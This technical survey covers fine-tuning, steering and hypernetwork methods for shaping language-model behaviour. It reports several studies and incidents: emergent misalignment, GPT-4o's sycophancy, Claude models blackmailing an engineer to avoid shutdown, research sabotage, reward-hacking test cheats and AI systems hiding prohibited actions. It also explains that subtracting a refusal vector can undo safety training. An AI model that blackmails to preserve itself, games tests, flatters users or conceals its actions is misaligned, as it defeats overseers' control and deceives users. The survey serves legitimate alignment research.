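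Reinforcement learning needs no example replies. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes its own replies to a prompt, a program rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. If four replies earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.45, and a typical update raises the probability of the last and lowers the others. A common objective is to maximise the average of

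r(x, y) − β · log( p_θ(y|x) / p₀(y|x) )

where r is the reward and the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. OpenAI trains its chat models in both ways, first on replies written by people or existing models and then with rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.

### LoRA

A developer can let training change every weight, or restrict it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two small matrices whose product corrects it:

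W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, so A and B contain far fewer numbers than W. For an input vector h, the layer now computes Wh + B(Ah). A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a correction to the output. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can add BA to W once and run the model as before.

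With r = 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, and the layer's output becomes

Wh + (a · h) b

The layer adds the vector b in an amount that depends on how closely the input matches a. Ordinary activation steering also adds a vector, but in the same amount regardless of the input. LoRA can therefore learn when to apply the correction, for example in letters to customers but not in computer code. This depends on the training data. If the dataset contains no code, nothing in training penalizes applying the correction to code as well.

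### What training offers that a prompt does not

A trained behaviour doesn't depend on an instruction that a long conversation can dilute or that has to compete for attention with other rules in a system prompt. Training also changes which outputs a model can produce. In Cheng and colleagues' formality test, prompting did not get SmolLM3-3B to every level of the scale. A developer who needs one of the missing levels may have to change the model.

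The third advantage is that training can connect a number such as "formality 0.3" to the developer's own scorer. Nguyen and colleagues made an early attempt at this with a method called MCTune. They took existing sets of prompts and replies and used a language-analysis tool to measure 14 properties of each reply, including its number of words, number of different verbs and reading ease. Then they added some of those measurements, f(y), to the prompt as tags and trained with the usual loss:

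L = − Σₖ log p_θ(yₖ | x, f(y), y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

The tags always describe the reply that follows, so the model can lower its loss by learning what they mean. Each example had between one and five tags, chosen at random, because a user may want to control only word count.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 45,000 examples from one dataset and, separately, 40,000 from another. They tested on unseen prompts, setting the requested values by shifting the measured ones by random amounts and discarding impossible combinations, such as more distinct words than total words. The MCTune model came closer to the requested values than both the same model with ordinary instruction tuning and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT-3.5 comparison is uneven because the other two models had trained on the same kind of data as the test. A GPT-4 judge preferred MCTune's answers to those of the ordinarily tuned model 51.25%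 of the time, so the added control did not reduce quality.

The model was worse at hitting exact values. When asked to define inflation in 54 words with nine verbs, it produced 56 words and nine verbs. When asked for 109 words and 15 verbs, it produced 113 and 16. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it follows the tags loosely and "struggles" with exact figures.

Those word counts come from the analysis tool, which counts punctuation marks as words and splits "can't" in two. By an ordinary count the replies have 52 and 100 words, which puts the longer one nine words under its target, while the tool's count puts it four over. The model learned the tool's definition of a word because its training data used it. The longer reply also wrongly states that raising prices on purpose "is called deflation", an error that none of the 14 measures would detect.

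MCTune's loss compares tokens with an example and doesn't measure the length of a reply the model writes for itself. A reward can be based on the finished text, as it was when Chang and colleagues rewarded low steering error.

### Adjusting a behaviour after training

Training normally gives a model the new behaviour at a single strength. If the bank's assistant turns out too warm, the developer cannot simply reduce the change to 80%. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the same limitation on a larger scale, noting that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". MCTune's tags provide an adjustable setting, but only for properties the developer chose before training.

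LoRA appears to offer a more general dial, since a developer can multiply the correction by a strength s and use W + sBA. At s = 0 this is the original model and at s = 1 the trained one. Behaviour between those points need not change in proportion. Take two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and corrections D₁ and D₂, and ignore everything else in the network. Together they compute

(W₂ + sD₂)(W₁ + sD₁) = W₂W₁ + s(W₂D₁ + D₂W₁) + s²D₂D₁

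Halving s halves the middle term and quarters the last one. A real model has dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, and ordinary training uses only s = 1, so the developer has to measure the behaviour at several strengths and relabel the scale. Since s multiplies the whole correction, the developer also can't use it to turn down an unwanted habit while keeping the warmth.

### Learning more than the examples show

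The best-known case of fine-tuning affecting unrelated behaviour is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

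The code alone did not cause this. In a control experiment, a model trained on the same flawed code stayed aligned when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. One plausible explanation is that flawed code given without warning is evidence of a malicious author, and a model can learn to imitate the code either by picking up a narrow coding habit or by becoming more like such an author in general. The training loss doesn't distinguish between these. When the prompt includes the classroom request, the same code doesn't imply malice.

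Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for a model that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples. This doesn't prove that none exist, but it suggests that adjusting the schedule does little to prevent emergent misalignment.

Their other results are more useful to a developer. The misalignment varied across questions, and activations recorded before the narrow training could partly predict which answers would be misaligned after it. The training also moved activations in similar directions for the training prompts and unrelated test questions, which fits the model having learned one broad change and applied it to both.

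Reading fine-tuning examples may not reveal how training on them will change a model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises work on "subliminal learning" from July 2025, in which training on a misaligned model's reasoning could make another model misaligned, even though the reasoning itself was aligned.

Training with rewards can also produce unintended behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

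A simple example shows how a useful reward can lead to flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.95 to 0.87. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.14 to 1.10. Training reinforces the higher-scoring reply, so a change in the weight alone can teach the model to flatter, even though nobody asked for flattery.

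The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. It began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

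### Learning less than the examples show

Fine-tuning can also generalise too little, changing behaviour only in situations close to the training examples. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

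In a fictional test from Anthropic's research on blackmail, a model working as an agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter of two accounts of this research. In the longer account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model was using tools on its own.

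In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the safety training had become tied to the Claude character, and that the model otherwise relied on what it had learned from science fiction. Even after later training, models gave different answers to "what do you think?" and "what does Claude think?".

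Training a model on scenarios like those in the test worked poorly. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios that similarly tempted the model to misbehave, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour over three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Training on scenarios like the test can therefore make the test less informative without making the model much safer.

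Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can generalise well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train away ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced each fault, and the gains carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not used, to audits over several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public benchmarks, and the agents could try one method after another against several of them at once. The results therefore suggest that good generalisation is achievable for faults that developers can already measure. Sycophancy did not meet that condition at OpenAI in April 2025, because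 the company had no release test for it.

### Losing earlier abilities

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the training examples don't cover, a problem researchers call forgetting. The weights a model uses to write formal letters also contribute to arithmetic and translation, and a loss computed only on letters does not penalise damage to those skills.

Supervised training tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two at similar levels of success on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's replies on the new task had moved from those of the original model. They measured this distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

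D = Σ p_new(y) · log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) )

Suppose a bank wants formal greetings. The original model opens with "Hi" 60% of the time, "Dear customer" 30% and "Esteemed patron" 10%. Supervised training on letters that all begin "Esteemed patron" moves all the probability to that phrase, so D is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. A model rewarded for any formal greeting can earn the full reward by dropping "Hi" and keeping the other two in their old proportions, now 75% and 25%. Then D is log 2.5, or 0.92. Both models always greet customers formally, but the second has moved much less from the original. Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to the original model because it reinforces replies the model already produces, while supervised examples can include replies it would rarely produce.

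Neither method always causes forgetting. MCTune's supervised training kept general answer quality at least as high as ordinary tuning did, and Chen and colleagues' agents largely preserved their general capability. But a model that keeps its abilities can still change in other ways. GPT-4o became sycophantic through a process that included reinforcement learning, and evaluations covering mathematics, coding and chat did not reveal the sycophancy.

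### Explaining bad examples away

Some training data contains behaviour that the developer doesn't want but cannot easily remove, such as programming solutions that cheat by special-casing the tests. Inoculation prompting deals with this by adding an instruction to cheat to the training prompts, which the developer then leaves out at deployment. According to Anthropic's blog summary of the October 2025 result, a model trained on demonstrations of cheating, with prompts that requested it, did not learn to cheat.

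This is probably because the training loss pushes up each example token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model would cheat with probability 0.05, the push is 0.95. If an instruction to cheat raises that probability to 0.8, the push falls to 0.2, because the prompt already accounts for most of what the example contains. Betley and colleagues' classroom request probably protected their control model in a similar way.

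Kutasov and colleagues reversed this trick by placing an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved replies in the training data. The instruction makes good behaviour less likely, so training on those replies changes the model more. This reduced misbehaviour further than training without the instruction.

Inoculation requires the developer to know about the unwanted behaviour and be able to describe it. It also does nothing to discourage the behaviour when a later prompt asks for it.

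### Steering while the model trains

*Persona Vectors* (2025), from a team including Anthropic researchers, supplies the unwanted trait through activations. Given the trait's name and a short description, a language model writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as to be sycophantic and to be candid, and questions to ask under each. The vector is the average activation for replies that show the trait minus the average for replies that don't.

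The researchers then fine-tuned two small open models on data that made them malicious, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. They added the vector for the trait during training and removed it afterwards. Suppose fitting the examples requires a shift of 1.0 along the vector. If the added vector provides 0.8, fine-tuning only has to change the weights enough to provide the other 0.2, and only that shift remains after the vector is removed. This simplified account explains why pushing a model towards a trait during training can leave it with less of that trait.

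In tests on the three traits, this limited the change that the bad data would otherwise have caused. It also preserved general knowledge better than steering against the trait after training. Developers can use the same vectors to flag a dataset before training, by measuring how far its replies lie along the trait's direction compared with the model's own replies. As with inoculation, a developer has to identify the trait first, because a vector for malice offers no obvious protection against an unrelated trait, such as a tendency to favour refunds.

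### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to make good behaviour generalise more widely by changing the example replies. They kept the invented temptations but generated new replies under a system prompt that encouraged openness and respect for rules, then trained on those replies with the prompt removed. The model resisted temptation in both the old and new examples, but in the new ones it also discussed its values and explained its choice.

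| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Temptations resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Temptations resisted, with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last dataset resembles the tests least. In each example, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude for advice. Only the person faces the choice, and Claude uses no tools. A model trained on this dataset still did as well on the tests as one trained on 28 times as much test-like data, and it did better on a broader automated audit.

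Most of that success depended on a step before training, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training, so training on advice about dilemmas was not enough by itself. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from actions. Their results fit that view, but the rewriting may also have improved the replies in other ways, and no experiment isolates the effect of the reasons.

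Training models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, none of which described the test scenarios, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety exercises also produced a small but significant improvement.

Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from gaming its rewards if other parts of its training encourage it. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on the original test, but the researchers say their audits cannot rule out harmful autonomous action in other situations. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude and other AI systems had since directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

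## Activation steering: control from inside the model

Fine-tuning normally gives a model a behaviour at a single strength, along with whatever else it learned from the examples. With activation steering, a developer can choose a new strength for every reply. Most of the work is finding the right vector to add to the model's activations.

### Making a vector from contrasting examples

Turner and colleagues introduced the basic method, activation addition, in 2023. It subtracts the activations of one short prompt from those of a contrasting one. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues published contrastive activation addition, which averages this difference over many examples and has become the usual starting point.

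Suppose a developer wants a vector for formality. They collect formal and casual replies to the same questions, run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer. They average the activations for each set and subtract the casual average from the formal one to get the vector. When the model writes a new reply, a hook at that layer adds the vector, multiplied by a strength α, to each token's activation.

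Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Say two formal replies give (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and two casual ones give (0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Then:

- formal average = (2, 1, 0)
- casual average = (0, 1, 0)
- steering vector v = (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 0)

The third number varied within each set, perhaps with the topic, and averaging removed it. The second had the same average in both sets, so subtraction removed it. If the activation for the next token is (0.5, 1, −1), steering changes it as follows:

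- at strength 0.5: (0.5, 1, −1) + 0.5 · (2, 0, 0) = (1.5, 1, −1)
- at strength 1: (0.5, 1, −1) + 1 · (2, 0, 0) = (2.5, 1, −1)

Subtraction cancels only what the two sets have in common. If the formal replies are also longer, v will also partly encode reply length, just as a model fine-tuned on one agent's letters can learn to offer refunds.

### Other ways to find a direction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions before anyone has named a behaviour. It is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time:

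activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is (usually zero) and dᵢ is a fixed vector, which a developer can add to the residual stream like any other steering vector. Choosing the feature is difficult because one that becomes active on formal text doesn't necessarily make the model write formally. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, based on the inputs that activate it, and an output score, based on its effect on the output. In two Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered well and kept the text fluent, while those with only a high input score had little effect. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) likewise found that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

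SAE features performed poorly on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the AxBench results understate how well these features can steer a model.

A developer can also learn the vector by gradient descent. ReFT-r1, a method introduced with AxBench, freezes the weights and adjusts one vector until example replies that show the behaviour become more probable. It uses the ordinary loss from supervised fine-tuning but trains only a few thousand numbers. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that this loss neglects preferences, which developers use to train chat models. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), starts from pairs of replies to the same instruction x: an ordinary reply y, and a reply yᶜ that includes the target concept. With the vector added,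 the training program computes

Δ⁺ = (β / |yᶜ|) · log p(yᶜ | x) − (1 / |y|) · log p(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The factor β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model finds yᶜ much less likely than y. A second score, Δ⁻, swaps the roles of the two replies. To compute it, the program removes the direction from each activation h:

h − ( max(h · v, 0) / ‖v‖² ) · v

With v = (2, 0, 0), this turns (1.5, 1, −1) into (0, 1, −1). The loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), so training favours a vector that introduces the concept when added and suppresses it when removed.

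Unlike direct preference optimisation, RePS doesn't penalise a steered model for moving away from the original. Wu and colleagues left out this penalty because they reason that the original model would almost never write some of the replies a developer wants, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. They trained on 72 pairs per concept and randomly varied the steering strength so that the vector would work at more than one strength.

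The easiest source of steering vectors may be the model itself. Each neuron in a multilayer perceptron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, they used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons from open-weight models. The selection was based on the passages that activate each neuron, an automatic description of it, and an estimate of what it contributes to the output. Steering with these neurons' vectors worked about as well as trained methods, without a trained dictionary or labelled examples.

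Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because many respond to unrelated inputs. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), also examines what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also conclude that neurons can be described concisely. As with SAE features, a vector's effect on the output is a better guide to steering than the inputs that trigger it.

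### The case for steering

If the bank's assistant is too warm, a developer can lower α from 1 to 0.8 and see the difference in the next reply, without rewording a prompt or retraining the model. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly, whereas OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. A negative α steers the model toward the opposite behaviour, though that may be harder to produce than the behaviour itself.

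Steering can also work with very little data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that a vector trained on one example can affect refusal, invented information and other behaviour across many inputs. Developers can also combine steering with prompting. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues subtract a model's activations without an instruction from its activations with it. Adding the difference to the model's activations improved compliance with instructions about format, length and the inclusion of particular words. Since each instruction has its own vector, a developer can strengthen an instruction that the model often fails to follow.

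A user can't disable a steering vector with a prompt, as they sometimes can a system prompt, because the hook that applies the vector runs regardless of what the user writes. When Wu and colleagues used RePS to suppress a concept, the suppression withstood prompts that defeated a written prohibition.

The change is also small enough to examine. A developer knows which layer it affects and can measure how far any reply already lies along the vector. This proved useful in autumn 2026, after GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights without training. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit, which had attracted wide attention as a new kind of programming, was a form of activation steering. Astra had compared short synthetic texts with and without repetition, found a direction that isolated the small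 model's habit of looping, and changed the weights to push activations along it. The size of the push depended on the current activation, as in a rank-one LoRA, where the layer adds (a · h) b. Once the researchers knew this, they could improve the edit by training a, which sets the strength of the push, and keeping b fixed.

### Which behaviours respond

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested how far these advantages extend across 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit the opposite or something neutral, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. They computed the steering vector as the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then rated the steered replies from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance. The table compares the steered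 model's average ratings for the target behaviour with those of the same model when simply instructed to play the part.

| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

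Formatting rules, the fifth kind, gave mixed results. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. Steering towards neuroticism changes how the model says almost anything. Sounding like Marie Curie requires particular facts at particular moments, and adding the same vector to every token doesn't retrieve them. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. When Bas and Novak compared each category's best score at any steering strength, archetypes and formatting scored highest, above personality and misalignment. They don't reconcile the two rankings. Public figures ranked last in both, so the conclusion is better supported for them. All the vectors also came from one layer of one small model, and some of the behaviours that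 steering failed to produce might respond at another layer.

Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and about 80 for prompted replies. These averages cover all the trials, so they may include steering strengths that no developer would choose.

As steering strength rose from 1 to 20, the target behaviour increased, peaked at a low or moderate setting, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the strongest settings, where the text was too incoherent to show much of any trait. A few behaviours, mostly formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

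If a behaviour first strengthens and then weakens as the steering strength α increases, α is harder to use as a dial. Two values of α can give the same behaviour score even though only one produces readable text. An automatic controller that raises α whenever the behaviour is too weak works before the peak, but past it each increase weakens the behaviour and prompts another increase. The controller therefore needs an upper limit on α, which the developer has to find separately for each behaviour.

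Even at low strengths, equal increases in strength don't have equal effects. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* notes that adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length. In the three-number example, the original activation is 1.5 long and lies at 71 degrees to v. Strength 0.5 reduces the angle to 43 degrees and strength 1 reduces it to 30, so the second step turns the activation about half as far as the first. The length grows to 2.1 and then 2.9. Strengths also don't carry over between vectors, because doubling every number in v has the same effect as doubling α. This is one reason why some researchers work with strengths below 1 and others with strengths of 10.

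### Predicting whether a vector will work

Developers would like to judge a vector before trying it on thousands of replies, but Bas and Novak found no sign that vectors steer better when the two sets of examples are further apart. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and success was −0.045, and separation accounted for 0.2% of the variation in success.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reached the opposite result, that datasets with better-separated activations are easier to steer. It also found that steering works better when the differences within the training data point in similar directions. The size of the average difference is a poor guide to whether they do. Suppose two pairs of examples differ by (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). Their average difference is (2, 0, 0), which describes both pairs fairly well. Two other pairs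 that differ by (2, 9, 0) and (2, −9, 0) have the same average, but it describes neither well. The two datasets are equally separated if "separation" means only the distance between the average activations, but the first is much better separated if the measure also accounts for scatter. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they appear to, and a developer should check whether the differences point in similar directions as well as how far apart the averages are.

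More examples also help. Bas and Novak found that ten were enough to capture a direction, while a hundred or more allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent. The direction is an average, so its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and α multiplies whatever error remains. With ten times as many examples, a developer can steer about three times as strongly (√10 ≈ 3.2) with the same amount of noise.

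### From one input to the next

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on a particular input. Suppose it raises a behaviour score by 30 points on 70 out of 100 prompts and lowers it by 30 points on the rest. The average gain of 12 points makes the vector look like a weak but harmless control, although it moves the behaviour in the wrong direction on the other 30 prompts.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that success varied widely between concepts, and that some behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength. In some cases, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. Accidental patterns in the data also accounted for much of the variation between individual inputs. For instance, if most of the positive examples in a multiple-choice dataset have "A" as the answer, the vector may partly mean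 "choose A". It will then seem to work when A is the desired answer and backfire when B is. The paper concluded that steering vectors in their current form are "not a panacea".

Some later work suggests, more encouragingly, that many failures come from careless extraction. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods and kinds of expert. Its vectors came from comparing prompts with and without an opening instruction, such as one to play someone afraid of marriage. Every prompt to Llama-3.1-8B ends with the same four tokens, which introduce the assistant's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. Vectors taken from the opening marker successfully steered 74.5% of fears, but those from the closing marker only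 10.3%. For moods, the closing marker worked better, at 99.0% against 72.5%.

No fixed choice of token suits every concept, and with four tokens and 32 layers there are 4³² combinations, far too many to try. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead pick, at each layer, the token that attends most to the opening instruction, assuming that it carries most of the instruction's effect. This raised the average success rate from 49.3% with the closing marker to 78.2%. Also using attention to weight the examples and select the layers raised it to about 95%. A failure to steer is therefore often due to a poor vector rather than a behaviour that cannot be steered. But success in this test means that the replies expressed the concept, so it does not measure side effects.

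Better extraction may not help when a behaviour with one name has several parts inside the model. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same vectors at the same strength while models filled in questionnaires about risk and while they made risky choices. Across nine extraction methods and four open models, the directions that controlled what a model said about its risk-taking were largely separate from those that controlled what it did. A developer who tunes a "caution" vector by asking the model how cautious it is could therefore change its answer without changing its behaviour.

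### Whether concepts are directions

The idea that a single vector can stand for formality or caution comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Chris Olah of Anthropic set out two parts of the hypothesis in 2024. The first, composition as addition, is that a model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, is that an activation extending further along a direction represents a more intense concept or greater confidence that it applies. If both hold, a developer can adjust a concept's intensity by changing α, and can combine "formal" and "cautious" by adding the two vectors.

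The success of steering is evidence for the hypothesis, and so is the success of simple linear detectors, which detect concepts by taking the dot product of an activation with a vector.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both parts of the hypothesis in commonly used language models. In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find one direction that steers the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. Each strength steers only for its own task, so increasing the strength switches the model from one task to another. In the second experiment, two vectors each steer for a different task, but their sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

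Ordinary network components can produce both effects. Let r(x) be x when x is positive and zero otherwise, which is how the simplest artificial neurons behave. Three such neurons can respond to strength α in the combination

r(α − 1) − 2r(α − 2) + r(α − 3)

This gives 0 at strength 1, 1 at strength 2, and 0 again at strengths 3 and 4, so anything that depends on it switches on only in the middle of the range. For sums, an example is a neuron that computes r(x + y − 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each leave it at zero, but adding both activates it. A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, which gives an optimiser many ways to find a direction with effects like these, though Hewitt's vectors may work differently.

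The first result means that tests at strengths 2 and 4 can't guarantee what happens at 3. The second means that vectors which pass their tests separately still need testing together. Five vectors, each off or at one of four strengths, have 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. The tests should also cover more than the target behaviour. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks on the steered model, and notes that many steering papers either skip such checks or underestimate the damage.

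The best reply to Hewitt is that these vectors were found by adversarial optimisation, so they reveal little about the natural directions that the model itself uses. A difference of means or an SAE feature would count as natural, and nobody would expect the average difference between formal and casual replies to have a different kind of effect at double the strength. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call such directions more natural, since averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are strange objects too, and vectors found by gradient descent steer better. Hewitt argues that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

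That answer counts against the hypothesis as a general law, but less against a weaker version, which Hewitt accepts, that some directions behave linearly over some range. Shone and Dunlap support the weaker version with evidence that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. In a small experiment, *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* trained 20 LoRAs to find new behaviours in a Qwen model, and five of them matched a linear vector that a person could interpret. Developers can also train for linearity. RePS varies the steering strength during training, which discourages a vector from changing its meaning within the sampled range, but it doesn't train on sums with other vectors. Steering strength is therefore a usable control, but developers need to measure its effects for each vector and each combination.

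### What a bare vector lacks

A developer has to read the model's activations to make a vector from examples, and change those activations to use it. The commercial interfaces to leading models generally take in text and return text, so most customers can't steer those models unless the provider builds the control for them. They can steer open-weight models, but a vector made for one model is generally useless in another because the layers and coordinates differ. A new version of the same model may also need new vectors.

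Providers have a reason to withhold this access, because someone who can add a vector for caution can also subtract the one for refusal. Davarmanesh and colleagues describe this subtraction as a far more direct way to expose a model's weaknesses than searching for an unusual prompt. Bas and Novak used steering to raise scores for hallucination (inventing facts) more than 60 points above those achieved by prompting, and they warn that anyone with access to activations could undo safety training with simple arithmetic.

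Even with full access to a model, a developer can't get a steering vector just by describing the behaviour they want. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as "lists of raw numbers" and "opaque to a human reader". The vector (2, 0, 0) means "formal" only because somebody sorted the examples into formal and casual. To get "formal, but still friendly to children", the developer has to write new examples, extract another vector and find its working range of strengths. Descriptions of SAE features and neurons help a little, since a developer can search them for "formal". But they cover only what the model represents as one unit, and a description based on what activates a feature may not match how the feature affects the output. To turn a written request into a matching vector, the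 developer needs another network trained to translate between words and vectors.

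## Turning a written request into an internal change

A developer could train such a translating network once and use it for every later request. Given the text "Formal, but still friendly to children", the network would produce a steering vector or weight change without new examples or another training run. The request would be as easy to write as a prompt, and the hook that applies the vector would still run regardless of what the user typed.

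### HyperSteer

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, built a hypernetwork that produces steering vectors for Gemma-2, an open model from Google, in versions with 2 and 9 billion weights. Suppose a user asks how to sort a list of numbers, and the developer wants the answer in C++ syntax. The system works in four steps:

1. Gemma reads the user's question, and the program records its activations at layer 20.
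2. The hypernetwork, a copy of Gemma with some of its later layers removed, reads the developer's request. Each of its layers also has cross-attention, which works like ordinary attention but brings in information from another network, in this case the recorded activations.
3. A small perceptron converts the hypernetwork's final activation for the last token of the request into a vector.
4. The program adds this vector to Gemma's residual stream at layer 20, at every token.

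In symbols, for a user's prompt x and a steering request s:

steered activation = activation + Δ(x, s)

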